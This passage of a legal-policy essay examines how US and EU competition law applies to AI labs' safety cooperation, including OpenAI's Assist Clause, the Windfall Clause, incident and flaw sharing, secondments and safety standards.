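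But in 1987 a trial judge found the association's boycott of chiropractors illegal under the rule of reason, and the appeals court upheld that judgment in 1990. The chiropractors objected to doctors' refusal to work with them, and doctors remained free to reject unscientific treatments in their own practice. By analogy, a code that told AI engineers only how to do their own work would be safer in court than one that also forbade them to deal with careless labs. It would also do less about the race, because a lab that hired people from outside the profession could carry on as before.

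### The law in 2025 and 2026

The doctrine has changed little in recent years. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down limits on education-related benefits for college athletes. According to NSPE's article, the Court reaffirmed the engineers' case and held that anyone who wants an exception to the Sherman Act should ask Congress for it. In 2025, a federal court in South Carolina still quoted the Supreme Court's *California Dental Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (1999) on the need to examine a restraint's circumstances, details and logic. A federal court in New York held that a soccer league suing the US Soccer Federation was not entitled to have the jury apply only a quick-look analysis.

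Newer scholarship mostly applies this settled law to AI. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) concludes that joint testing, incident reports and similar work would probably be lawful under the rule of reason. His June 2026 article is much more doubtful about agreements to hold back. It warns that a court might treat a coordinated pause as a per se illegal restriction on output, and that even under the rule of reason the court might follow the 1978 case and refuse to accept safety as a justification. Felstead cites no ruling on a safety agreement between AI labs, so he is predicting from older cases about other industries.

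The doctrine of ancillary restraints helps to explain why his two conclusions differ. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) uses it to separate lawful collaboration between AI companies from unlawful coordination. A restriction is more likely to be lawful if it is reasonably necessary to a joint project that benefits competition. For example, two labs building a shared set of safety tests might agree to keep the questions secret, because the tests would be useless once models had trained on the answers. If the labs agree only to release their models later, there is no joint project that requires the delay.

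Even cooperation that seems protective can attract antitrust objections. In 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, exclusive access to the Claude Mythos model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Madhavi Singh warned in ProMarket, a competition-policy publication, that this arrangement might count as a joint refusal to deal with the companies left out, and so could be illegal per se. The Indiana case makes per se illegality less likely, because the Court confined that rule mainly to boycotts that punish people for dealing with a competitor. Her complaint would be more plausible under the rule of reason, because Google could secure its own browser months before smaller rivals could use the same model on theirs.

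Anyone advising a lab has to consider the burden of being sued as well as the chance of losing. Felstead expects the general counsel to ask whether the company wants to spend years in litigation, with triple damages at stake and class actions likely to follow. A lawyer could therefore fully accept O'Keefe's argument and still advise the lab not to be the first to test it in court.

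## EU law and the promise to stop competing

A lab that sells its models in Europe must also satisfy EU competition law, whatever a US court decides. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is the counterpart of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Paragraph 1 bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between EU countries and have the restriction of competition as their "object or effect". Paragraph 3 exempts agreements that meet four conditions.

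Hua and Belfield apply both paragraphs to OpenAI's Assist Clause. The clause is a hard case for the law because it would deliberately end competition between two leading labs, whereas many safety proposals restrict competition as a side effect.

### What Article 101 covers

Even a gentlemen's agreement counts as an agreement under Article 101 if the companies share an intention to behave in a certain way. The article also covers concerted practices, in which companies don't reach an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition.

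An agreement to stop competing can break EU law as soon as companies make it, even if they never carry it out. This matters for proposals that would take effect years later. If two labs agreed today that whichever fell behind would help the other finish AGI, they could be in breach immediately, even if neither ever came close to building it.

A charitable mission does not exempt an organisation from Article 101, which applies to any "undertaking", meaning an entity engaged in economic activity. A non-profit organisation can be an undertaking if private companies provide, or could provide, the same service. Hua and Belfield expect that even the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and charities, would count as one.

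Some agreements are restrictions "by object", the nearest EU equivalent of per se illegality. They are harmful enough by nature that an authority doesn't have to prove any effect on the market. Examples include fixing prices, limiting output and paying a competitor to delay a product. For other agreements, the authority has to show an appreciable effect on competition, actual or likely. That effect can be a loss of innovation or quality as well as a rise in prices.

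The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) replaced the 2011 guidelines that Hua and Belfield used. In the new guidelines, the Commission, which enforces the article, accepts that "by object" has a strict meaning. Authorities have to consider an agreement's content, aims and context, including any benefits to competition that are significant and specific to it. Labs could therefore argue that their agreement is too unfamiliar to condemn without studying its effects. But the Commission also says that it can infer harm from an agreement's particular features and may condemn a type of agreement it has never condemned before.

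### Four conditions for an exemption

A restrictive agreement is void unless it meets all four conditions in paragraph 3, and the companies have to prove that it does.

| Condition | What labs would have to show for a safety agreement |
|---|---|
| It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress | How the agreement makes AI safer, by how much and when |
| Consumers get a fair share of the benefit | Users gain more from safety than they lose through higher prices or later releases |
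| Its restrictions are indispensable | No practicable and less restrictive method, such as outside audits, would do the same job |
| It doesn't eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market | Enough capable rivals remain |

Hua and Belfield compare this exemption to the US rule of reason. Unlike a per se illegal agreement in the United States, a restriction by object can in theory still qualify, which could help labs. However, Hua and Belfield say such a defence tends to be difficult in practice.

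They also mention a way around paragraph 1 that needs no exemption. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a professional rule for lawyers fell outside the ban because the rule could reasonably be considered necessary for the proper practice of law. A European version of O'Keefe's code for AI engineers might rely on this case. But the rule in *Wouters* had a public-law character, which a code written by a private society of engineers would lack.

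Companies escape Article 101 when national law requires their conduct or leaves them no room to compete. According to the European Commission, the article still applies when officials merely encourage companies to pursue a public goal through self-regulation. On that reasoning, the White House Accord would not protect its signatories in Europe if their meetings on safety standards led to an agreement that restricted competition.

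### Foreign companies and penalties

Two American labs can break EU law with an agreement made in California. The Commission can act if the agreement has immediate, substantial and foreseeable effects in the EU, or if the companies carry it out there. Hua and Belfield expect the Commission would usually have jurisdiction, because the AI market is likely to be global and the big labs are likely to have European subsidiaries.

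Fines for an intentional or negligent breach can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, so a lab that took in €20 billion a year could have to pay €2 billion. The largest fine Hua and Belfield cite is Google's €4.3 billion over Android in 2018, although that case concerned abuse of a dominant position, not an agreement between rivals.

A rich lab might be willing to pay a fine if it believed it was preventing a catastrophe, but Hua and Belfield explain why this wouldn't work. The Commission can order the companies to end the agreement, then charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they disobey. It once charged Microsoft €1.5 million a day. It can also impose temporary measures before it reaches a decision, though it rarely does.

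Private claims can cost a company more than the fine. When Hua and Belfield wrote, a British claim on behalf of 46 million consumers was seeking £14 billion from Mastercard for conduct the Commission had not fined.

Secrecy probably wouldn't protect the labs for long. A competitor that had fallen behind could complain to the Commission to hold back the leaders, and it could supply evidence if it had taken part in the early discussions. Powerful complainants helped start many Commission investigations, including those of Google and Microsoft.

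### When a public promise becomes an agreement

In the Assist Clause of its Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI's example of a typical trigger is a better-than-even chance that the other project will succeed within two years. OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

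Article 101 doesn't apply if OpenAI made this promise entirely by itself. A company is free to announce that it will one day stop making a product.

The position is less clear if other labs copy the promise. Suppose Anthropic and Google DeepMind each responded to OpenAI by publishing its own Assist Clause. Hua and Belfield warn that an authority could treat the exchange of public announcements as a way of reaching a common understanding about future conduct. Each lab would then know that its rivals planned to stand aside in certain circumstances, which would reduce the uncertainty that competition law is meant to preserve.

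Their main text states that the Commission "has held" that public announcements can amount to an agreement, but in the supporting case, a 2016 investigation of container shipping companies that announced price increases in advance, the Commission reached only a preliminary view that the announcements broke the law. The case also gives weaker support because the companies were announcing prices that customers might pay within weeks, whereas an Assist Clause concerns an event that may never happen.

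EU law also allows companies to adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. A lab that read OpenAI's Charter, found it persuasive and independently adopted the same policy should be safe. But it would be difficult to prove that the lab acted independently, especially if its executives had discussed the idea with OpenAI's. Hua and Belfield therefore advise labs not to contact competitors to persuade them to adopt the clause.

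American plaintiffs have since tried a similar argument about a different proposal. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the four subscribers who sued the labs in September 2026 built their complaint from the companies' public statements about slowing down. These include Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The case shows that lawyers will look for evidence of an agreement in executives' public statements, but because it arises under US law, it doesn't show how the Commission would treat an Assist Clause.

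### Carrying out the promise

Even if the promise is lawful, carrying it out could be a separate breach. Hua and Belfield distinguish two ways OpenAI could do so. It could work with the leading lab, for example through a joint research project, a joint venture or a merger. A merger might also need approval under separate EU rules. Or OpenAI could act alone, by slowing down its own work, putting researchers on leave or moving them from AGI to safety.

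The second way falls outside Article 101 if OpenAI acts alone, but it could still become a breach if the two labs discussed when or how OpenAI would stop. Acting alone would be difficult. The clause commits OpenAI to assist the rival as well as to stop competing, and OpenAI expected to work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". OpenAI would also have to estimate how close a rival was to AGI to know whether the clause had been triggered. The rival would have the best evidence, but could hardly share its research plans without creating another legal problem.

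If both making the promise and carrying it out were unlawful, the Commission could treat them as a "single and continuous infringement". It would have to show that the companies shared an overall plan, that each meant to contribute to it, and that each knew about the others' unlawful conduct or could have foreseen it and accepted the risk. A lab could then be liable for what other participants did while it took part. The five-year time limit for a penalty would also start only when the whole infringement ended, so the Commission might still be able to penalize a promise made in 2018 and carried out in 2028.

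To reduce this risk, Hua and Belfield suggest that each lab decide for itself how to carry out the clause, without discussing the rules with the others. They think this is more practical than avoiding all discussion of the goal, because labs may need to know who else has made the promise before they can trust one another.

### The exemption for joint research

EU law automatically exempts some joint research from the ban through a "block exemption". An agreement that meets the exemption's conditions is lawful without individual proof that its benefits outweigh its harms. When Hua and Belfield wrote, a 2010 regulation set the conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) replaced it and is valid for 12 years.

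Competitors can use the exemption only if their combined market share is at most 25% when they make the agreement. If five labs had equal shares of the market for advanced models, any two would together have 40%, which is over the limit. Exceeding the limit doesn't make an agreement illegal, but the labs would then have to assess it individually under Article 101. Hua and Belfield estimate that concerns may begin at a combined share of roughly 40% to 50%, depending on other facts about the market.

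The limit doesn't apply to research on a product that would create an entirely new demand. The European Commission gives the example of a vaccine against a virus for which no vaccine exists. The limit still applies if the product would replace an older one. The Commission's example is the compact disc, which met the same demand as vinyl records.

In 2021 it was unclear which of these examples AGI would resemble, and Hua and Belfield thought it would probably fall somewhere between them. AGI now looks more like the compact disc, because the leading labs already sell general-purpose models to millions of customers, who would probably switch to an AGI for much of the same work.

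Several other conditions in the 2023 rules fit the Assist Clause badly:

- **The research must be joint.** Labs can use a shared team, hire a third party or divide the work between them. A lab that only agrees to stop isn't doing joint research.
- **Every party must have full access to the final results.** The labs can divide up the right to sell products based on the results, but a commercial lab must remain free to use them for further research. The leader would therefore have to let its helper study and build on the AGI.
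- **The labs can't limit later research.** During the project, the helper may agree not to pursue rival research in the same field. The exemption doesn't cover a ban that continues after the project ends.
- **The labs can't generally limit output or sales.** There are exceptions when they produce or sell the results together, but none for holding a product back because it is dangerous.

The access rule is sensible for a new car engine, because it stops one partner from keeping for itself what both have made. But it could be dangerous for AGI. If the leading lab had built a system that could help design a biological weapon, the exemption would require it to share the know-how with a second lab, when it might be safer to limit that knowledge to as few people as possible.

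The exemption is more useful for basic safety research. It sets no market-share limit when the work isn't yet closely related to a specific product or technology, and its definition of research includes technical testing. Two leading labs could probably use it to study how to detect deception in AI systems in general, for example. They would have more trouble if the project were really about improving the next version of each other's models.

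### Proving that less racing means more safety

If the block exemption did not apply, an authority would first ask how much competition the Assist Clause removed. Hua and Belfield say that joint research is most likely to be a problem when both companies could have developed the product alone, they are close to launching it and their remaining rivals are weak. OpenAI wrote the clause for nearly that situation. If OpenAI had no realistic chance of building AGI, its promise to stop competing would remove little competition, but it would also do little to ease the leader's fear of being overtaken.

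The labs would then need the individual exemption in paragraph 3. They could argue that cooperation would make AGI safer because it would be tested more thoroughly. EU law accepts safety as a benefit. In 1994, the Commission exempted a joint venture between the glass makers Asahi and Saint-Gobain, partly because their new car glass would make driving safer.

The glass makers could point to the glass itself as evidence of a benefit, but the labs' argument depends on a longer chain of causes, in which removing a competitor reduces the pressure on the leader, the leader spends more time on safety, and the extra time prevents accidents. Hua and Belfield warn that authorities generally assume the opposite, because they expect races to produce better products. The labs would need evidence that this race makes AI less safe, and a way to estimate how much.

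There is more evidence now than in 2021, but it may not be enough to justify an exemption. Reports that OpenAI cut its testing time to keep up with rivals support the link between competition and haste, but they don't show that the shorter tests missed a dangerous fault. The 2013 race model gives an exact probability of disaster, but only after someone has chosen a number for how much each team minds losing. An authority could reasonably refuse an exemption that relied on a number the labs had chosen themselves.

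The labs would still be better off than in the United States under the 1978 engineers' case, because in the EU they can at least try to prove that competition is dangerous.

If the two labs can't, Hua and Belfield suggest that they rely on ordinary savings, such as those from combining complementary technologies. These are easier to measure. But a defence based on efficiency would have little to do with the reason for the agreement, and if the labs did become more efficient together, they might reach AGI sooner and have less time for safety research.

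The labs would also have to explain why nothing milder would work. An authority could ask why one lab should give up its own AGI when the leader could accept regular outside audits instead. A good answer might be that if an audit found a fault, the leader would still fear that a rival would launch while it was fixing the fault. That answer again depends on proving that the fear makes labs careless.

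#### Whose safety counts

The benefits have to reach consumers in the market that the agreement affects. A user who gets a more reliable system clearly counts. It is less certain whether someone who never uses AI but might die in an accident it causes also counts, and the same uncertainty applied to O'Keefe's code of ethics.

The 2023 guidelines may help because they include a new chapter on sustainability agreements, in which competitors pursue a sustainability goal together. The chapter defines sustainability broadly enough to include social aims such as labour and human rights, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new EU horizontal cooperation antitrust rules* (2023). Benefits to society can count if the people who benefit overlap substantially with the customers who bear the cost. For example, drivers who pay more for cleaner fuel also breathe the cleaner air.

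Labs could make the same argument about a catastrophe, which would presumably harm their customers along with everyone else. The argument would be strongest for dangers that threaten nearly everybody and weaker for accidents in places where few people use the product. Labs would first have to persuade the Commission that AI safety is a form of sustainability. The definition is broad enough to make this arguable, but the Commission wrote the chapter to support the European Green Deal, its environmental programme, and the link to AI would be new.

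Under the chapter, some sustainability agreements fall outside paragraph 1, such as shared databases that help companies check their suppliers. Others can benefit from a safe harbour for sustainability standards, which Colangelo (2024) analyses in *The EU Commission’s Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*. An agreement to stop competing resembles neither kind, so the companies would still have to prove that it meets the four conditions in paragraph 3. Bellis argues in *The Undue Reliance on Article 101(3) TFEU* that the chapter already relies too heavily on that paragraph.

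The Commission invites companies with sustainability agreements to ask it for informal guidance, as Conventus Law explains. A lab with a serious proposal could ask before acting, which would be wiser than finding out in an investigation whether the Commission accepts its definition of sustainability.

### The catch-22

The last condition for an exemption is that the agreement must not eliminate competition. Hua and Belfield call this a "catch-22", because the more competition remains after OpenAI starts helping the leader, the more likely the agreement is to be lawful, but the less it will slow the race. If every serious competitor joined, the race would end and the agreement would probably be illegal.

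The 2013 race model gives a rough estimate of how much the promise could reduce the risk. In the earlier example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster was 60%. If the second lab then drops out as promised, and we ignore any help it gives the leader, the result depends on how far behind the third lab is. If the third lab trails the leader by 0.5 or more, the leader can be fully safe. If it trails by only 0.25, the leader can raise its safety level only to 0.5, and the chance of disaster is still 50%.

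A competition authority would be much happier with the second case because a capable rival remains, but the agreement also achieves little there for the same reason. The clause is most valuable when it removes the only rival close enough to worry the leader, which is also when the authority has the best reason to object.

Hua and Belfield propose slowing the race substantially while leaving enough competition to satisfy the law. They think this may happen anyway, since some companies will probably refuse to adopt the clause. But the number that refuse is unlikely to be right for both purposes, because the law requires the remaining companies to be real competitors, and in the race models one real competitor is enough to make the leader hurry.

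Labs that stopped racing to AGI could still compete on the price of existing models or the usefulness of products built on them, which might make the conflict less severe. But EU competition law covers innovation as well as existing products, so healthy competition over today's chatbots wouldn't necessarily excuse an agreement to have only one AGI project.

### What the safer versions cost

Hua and Belfield suggest several ways to reduce the legal risk. Most of them would also make the clause less useful, judging by the models of races and cooperation described earlier.

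| Their advice | What it could cost in safety |
|---|---|
| Adopt the clause alone, and don't urge rivals to do the same | Labs can't assure one another that they will all stand aside, so each has less reason to trust the others |
| Stop or slow down alone, without discussing it with the leader | The leader gets no direct help and may keep hurrying because it doesn't know that its rival has stopped |
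| If labs do cooperate, start early | They have to choose whom to help before they know who is ahead, or whether that lab will be careful |
| Leave enough competitors outside the arrangement | Those competitors keep up the pressure on the leader |
| Move the helper's staff to related work, such as AI safety, instead of closing its AI development | Probably little, although the helper could return to the race more easily |
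| Combine complementary skills and look for cost savings | The joint project may reach AGI sooner |

Moving staff to safety seems the best of these options. It keeps the second lab in business, which is preferable under the law, and adds to the work the clause was supposed to protect. The leader would have to believe that the staff wouldn't quietly move back, but a lab that had publicly reorganised its research would struggle to hide such a reversal from its own employees.

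Stopping alone is probably the safest course legally, and it might work better than the table suggests if the lab announced its decision publicly instead of privately telling the leader. Genuinely public information carries much less legal risk. The announcement could still cause legal trouble if it seemed to invite other labs to respond, so the lab would do best to describe what it had already done and say nothing about what it hoped its rivals would do.

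Hua and Belfield concede that leaving sufficient competition contradicts the main aim of the clause. Their advice is still useful to a company that has to obey current law. But it suggests that a single company could lawfully use the Assist Clause to restrain itself much more easily than labs could lawfully use it as a system for ending a race.

### Does the Assist Clause still stand?

OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise. Its website still carried the Charter, including the clause, in June 2026. The promise also survived the company's restructuring in 2025, when OpenAI negotiated new terms for its non-profit parent with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign concerned with the restructuring, lists the "stop-and-assist commitment" among the things OpenAI kept.

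OpenAI has given the promise to stop competing less prominence since then. In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles to guide the company's work, none of which includes such a promise. Altman did not say that the principles replaced the Charter, though he promised to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles changed.

He did write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could be harder to do legally than leaving the race, although it sounds milder. OpenAI can stop by itself, but collaborating with other labs before any of them proceeds would involve the contact between competitors that Article 101 is meant to cover.

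OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, which is unsurprising given its relations with Anthropic, its closest rival. Murgia's *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?* (September 2026) described a deep schism between the two companies that had led to a race toward ever more powerful models.

The wording also leaves almost everything to OpenAI's judgement. The company would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to AGI, and the two-year trigger is only an example of a "typical" condition. An executive who didn't want to stop competing could always decide that the rival wasn't careful enough. So the fact that OpenAI hasn't used the clause is weak evidence about whether competition law would have prevented it.

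### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is much easier to reconcile with Article 101, because a lab could keep competing while giving away part of an extraordinary profit, for instance one above $1 trillion or 1% of the world's economic output. It aims to share the wealth that advanced AI might otherwise concentrate in a few companies.

Hua and Belfield suggest that each lab could contract with a trust, which would collect the money and distribute it on humanity's behalf. As long as the trust didn't offer goods or services on a market, it wouldn't be an undertaking, and the contract would fall outside Article 101. But if the trust held voting shares in several labs, it could coordinate their behaviour, so Hua and Belfield would restrict it to distributing money or give each lab a separate fund.

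A lab might refuse to sign unless its rivals did, because it didn't want to be the only one giving away profits. The labs could then make a side deal, each promising the others that it would sign. Hua and Belfield call this an "agreement to agree", and it would be an agreement between competitors even if nobody wrote it down.

Such a deal wouldn't directly restrict competition, but it might give the labs a reason to sell less so that their profits stayed below the threshold. The strength of that incentive depends on how the clause calculates the payment. Suppose the rate is 20% and the threshold is $1 trillion. If a lab pays only on profits above the threshold, a profit of $1.01 trillion costs it $2 billion, and it still gains from growing. If it pays on its entire profit once it crosses the threshold, the same profit costs it $202 billion, and it would have to earn more than $1.25 trillion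 to keep more than it would have by stopping at $1 trillion.

The clause's supporters favour the first method, with rates that rise in steps. Hua and Belfield point out that a lab might still want to avoid crossing the threshold, because doing so could attract the attention of politicians and regulators, and investors might move their money to competitors that hadn't signed.

They nonetheless rate the legal risk as low. The side deal is unlikely to be a restriction by object, so the Commission would have to show that it was likely to reduce output or innovation. EU courts expect solid evidence of such effects. In a 1998 case about night trains, they rejected a finding that rested on speculation. It would be hard to prove how a company would behave when it is close to making a larger profit than any company ever has.

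Labs could reduce the risk further by signing without a side deal, though Hua and Belfield leave open whether any would. Labs could also add a duty to honour the clause in good faith to their articles of association. Directors who deliberately held back sales to avoid paying would then breach their duties to the company.

The Windfall Clause would do less than the Assist Clause to discourage labs from racing. It might slightly reduce the reward for winning, but a lab that expected to keep most of a trillion dollars would still have a strong reason to try to win.

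## Sharing information, checking one another and setting standards

Hua and Belfield examine fourteen forms of cooperation, including the Assist Clause and the Windfall Clause. The other twelve require much less of a lab. In most of them, the lab keeps competing while it tells rivals about dangers, lets others check its work or helps set standards for testing models. Labs could start on these twelve immediately. The table gives the purpose and main legal risk of each, with two kinds of standard sharing a row.

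| Form | Purpose | Main legal risk | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual monitoring | A lab audits a rival to see that it isn't cutting corners | The auditor learns the rival's research plans | Use an independent third party |
| Shared red teaming | Labs attack one another's systems to find weaknesses | Both sides reveal how their technology works | Share only what the test needs, within a separate team |
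| Incident sharing | Labs learn from one another's failures | Recent failures can reveal current research | Publish them, or pool them anonymously |
| Compute accounting | Labs report the computing power behind big projects | The figures reveal a lab's main cost | Let a third party release combined figures |
| "Heads-up" messages | Rivals can raise concerns before a release | The labs may end up agreeing to delay it | Send the material to a standards body |
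| Staff secondment | Researchers work at a rival lab, which builds trust | They carry secrets in both directions | Confine them to safety work, or send outside inspectors |
| Third-party audits | Outsiders verify what a lab claims | The auditor passes secrets on, or serves only some labs | Keep the auditor independent and open to all |
| Bounties | Labs pay people who report bias or safety faults | A competitor that reports a fault may reveal its own methods | Limit the report to the fault |
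| Secure hardware | Isolated areas on chips protect models and data | Labs may choose a design that excludes rivals | Treat it as a standard |
| Shared benchmarks and audit trails | Customers can compare and trace safety claims | The standard may shut out competitors | Open the process and the result to everyone |
| Publication and release norms | Dangerous research stays out of the wrong hands | Labs may agree to withhold products | Keep the norms voluntary, and prefer partial release |

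Bounties and secure hardware pose the least antitrust risk, because most bounty hunters don't compete with the lab that pays them, and labs and chip makers sell complementary products. Most of the other risks come from labs learning too much about one another.

### What rivals may tell one another

Under EU law, competitors can breach Article 101 just by exchanging information, if the exchange makes each less uncertain about what the other will do in the market. According to Hua and Belfield, the non-public information that matters most covers prices and costs, sales and capacity, research and its results, product plans, and dealings with customers.

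An information exchange like this can harm competition by helping companies predict each other's moves and adjust their own, or by helping cartel members catch anyone who cheats. The second harm complicates safety cooperation because the models described earlier suggest that labs would also need to detect cheating on their safety agreements.

Hua and Belfield say the risk is lower if the information is public, combines figures from several companies, or is old, or if the companies have only a small share of the market. The Commission has generally regarded information more than a year old as historic, though Hua and Belfield expect information about AI to become outdated much sooner. They think the threshold for market coverage is likely a combined share of 10%, which any two leading labs would probably exceed.

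Useful safety monitoring scores badly on all four, because a lab that wants to know whether its closest rival is being careful needs recent, confidential facts about that particular rival.

The Justice Department and the FTC once set numerical thresholds for similar factors. In guidance for health care providers, issued in 1996 and withdrawn in 2023, they said they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages if a third party ran it and the data were more than three months old. Each published figure also had to draw on at least five providers, with none contributing more than a quarter of it. Under the same test, at least five AI labs would have to take part, and a figure would not qualify if one lab contributed 30% of it.

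An exchange that falls under the EU ban can still qualify for exemption, and better safety counts as a benefit. However, the exemption requires that no less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit. Hua and Belfield doubt that labs could justify checking each other directly, because a research institute that doesn't compete with them could usually do it just as well. They make an exception for cases in which only competitors have the necessary skills and technology.

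That exception was easier to imagine in 2021, before specialist evaluators such as METR emerged. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with these evaluators, but it also describes doubts about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. If outsiders can't yet run the hardest tests, labs could still argue that they need one another for those tests.

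### One flaw in two models

Suppose a researcher at Lab A finds that disguising a question in a certain way makes the lab's model explain how to produce a nerve agent. Lab B uses a similar method to train its model to refuse such questions, so its model probably has the same flaw. She writes an internal report and wants to send it to someone she knows at Lab B. Applying Hua and Belfield's rules to each part of the report gives roughly the following advice.

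| What the report contains | What Lab B would learn | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The disguised question, and how often it works on Lab A's released model | How to look for the flaw | Pass it on |
| The general reason why it works | Why its own model may be vulnerable | Pass it on |
| The new training data and code that fixed it | How Lab A builds its models | Describe the idea and keep the details |
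| How much computing power the fix took | Part of Lab A's costs | Leave it out |
| The flaw is worse in a model Lab A hasn't released | What Lab A will sell next, and what it can do | Warn that stronger models may be more vulnerable, without mentioning this one |
| Lab A will release that model six weeks late | When Lab A will compete | Leave it out |

The last row carries the most antitrust risk. If Lab B replied that it would wait six weeks too, the two labs might have made a written agreement to restrict output. Lab B doesn't need the date to protect the public, because once it knows about the flaw, it can decide by itself whether to delay anything.

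The fifth row is harder because the omitted fact could matter for safety. A flaw that gets worse as models improve is more alarming than one that is fading, and Lab B might want to know how quickly it gets worse. Hua and Belfield would let labs argue for an exemption here if they share only the minimum needed to improve safety testing. Lab A's lawyers would have to decide what that minimum is, probably within a day or two.

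Waiting would make the report safer to send, since after a year it would reveal little about Lab A's current research. But by then both labs might have replaced the models in question, and somebody else might have found the flaw. Waiting is more useful for background facts. For example, Lab A could freely describe a training method it had abandoned long ago, unless it planned to use it again.

Combining labs' information works well for statistics but badly for specific flaws. An independent body could announce that four of the five leading models had failed a test without naming the models, but a lab couldn't fix the flaw until it knew what the test was. Combining figures also conceals very little when few labs contribute. If the body reports that two labs used 100 units of computing power in total, a lab that used 60 can work out that the other used 40.

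Publishing the whole report would nearly remove the competition problem, since Lab B would learn only what everyone else did, but it would also show criminals how to exploit the flaw before anybody had fixed it. To limit the risks of misuse and of a collusion charge, the labs could share the flaw privately at first and publish it once they have repaired their models.

Lab A could also send the report to an independent body, whose own researchers could try the disguised question on Lab B's model and tell Lab B what they found, without mentioning Lab A's costs or plans. They could later confirm publicly that Lab B had fixed the flaw. This would give Lab A a reason to trust Lab B without seeing Lab B's test results.

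That works only if the body makes its own use of the information it receives. If it forwards Lab A's report unchanged, or lets both labs read each other's files, the labs have exchanged information as if they had met. Hua and Belfield point out that when a trade association passes sensitive information between its members, EU law treats this as an exchange between the members themselves.

The go-between can be liable too. AC-Treuhand was a Swiss consultancy that helped run a cartel among makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics and rubber. It organised meetings and collected and processed the members' sales figures, but didn't make or sell peroxides itself. The European Commission fined it only €1,000, but in 2008 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the finding that it had broken competition law by helping the cartel. An AI safety institute that ran a private message service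 for labs would therefore have its own reason to care what was in the messages.

### Warnings before a launch

When OpenAI was preparing to announce GPT-2, it didn't know whether other labs would soon publish something similar. Holding back a dangerous model achieves little if another lab releases an equivalent the next month. In its report on what it had learned, OpenAI recommended better communication between AI organisations. For example, a lab could tell competitors about a coming release so that they can point out dangers.

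Hua and Belfield think discussing a planned release with rivals carries more antitrust risk than most forms of monitoring. It reveals a lab's future plans, which are the most sensitive kind of information, and gives rivals an occasion to agree on a delay. Even if the labs disagree about the danger and the release goes ahead, the rivals may have learned too much. Hua and Belfield suggest sending the information about the release to a standards body, which would compare it with criteria published in advance.

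They also advise labs not to defend heads-up messages by arguing that the messages build trust, because that benefit is too speculative. They would rely instead on preventing misuse, though they think even that would be hard to measure. The legal analysis thus differs considerably from the earlier theory of Askell and colleagues, who saw trust as one of the main things that could keep a careful lab careful.

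Secondment raises the same problem, because somebody from Lab A who spends six months at Lab B will hear about Lab B's plans in casual conversation. If the visit is part of a lawful joint research project, the EU's version of the ancillary restraints doctrine can leave the information exchange outside the ban. But the exchange must be directly connected to the project and no wider than the project requires, and the project must be impossible without it, not just harder.

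Contracts can limit what a seconded researcher may repeat, and managers can keep the researcher away from commercial teams. Hua and Belfield still expect leaks, because researchers can't forget what they learned at the other lab. They would prefer that a third party send in its own staff, who could write a periodic "trust report" on how reliable each lab's development was. This loses some of the benefit of secondment, since researchers who have worked together may trust each other in ways that a report can't reproduce.

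### Standards that raise the floor

Competition authorities generally like standards. A common test lets customers compare products, and companies then have a reason to do better on it. Under EU law, a voluntary standard that competes with several others usually falls outside the ban altogether. A standard strong enough to shape the market also stays outside it if it meets four conditions:

- Members remain free to develop alternatives and sell products that don't comply.
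- All competitors in the affected markets can take part in choosing the standard.
- The procedure is open and transparent, with fair rules for voting.
- Everyone can use the result on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

In *Allied Tube*, the US Supreme Court favoured safety standards that rested on expert judgement and guarded against biased members. Hua and Belfield apply conditions like these to the Partnership on AI. They thought its voluntary standards would probably influence the market because so many large companies belonged to it. It published its work and consulted the public, but had no formal vote and didn't make clear how it used the responses. They contrast this with the engineering association IEEE, which has published procedures and a right of appeal.

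A standard can exclude rivals without naming them. Hua and Belfield imagine a standard for audit trails, the logs of an AI system's design and operation. If it required one brand of logging software when an alternative was just as good, companies that had bought the alternative would have to pay to switch without any gain in safety. Similarly, a safety test that only a lab with a thousand researchers could afford to run might keep out a smaller lab with a safe model. But sometimes only an expensive test works, so cost alone doesn't show that the standard's writers meant to exclude anyone.

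A shared standard can also keep companies from doing better than it requires. On 8 July 2021, the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had done this with the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The companies had developed a system that injects a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue cleans the exhaust better but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. For more than five years, from 2009 to 2014, the carmakers discussed the technology at regular meetings. They agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges, and assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

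The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of roughly €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because it had never before condemned a cartel solely for limiting technical development. AI labs that did something similar now couldn't expect the same reduction.

The carmakers broke competition law by agreeing not to do better than emissions law required. The case didn't depend on their breaking any emissions law. Two labs that privately agreed to test each model for only the 90 days a regulator required would be in much the same position. They would be obeying the safety rule, but their agreement would have removed each lab's reason to test for longer.

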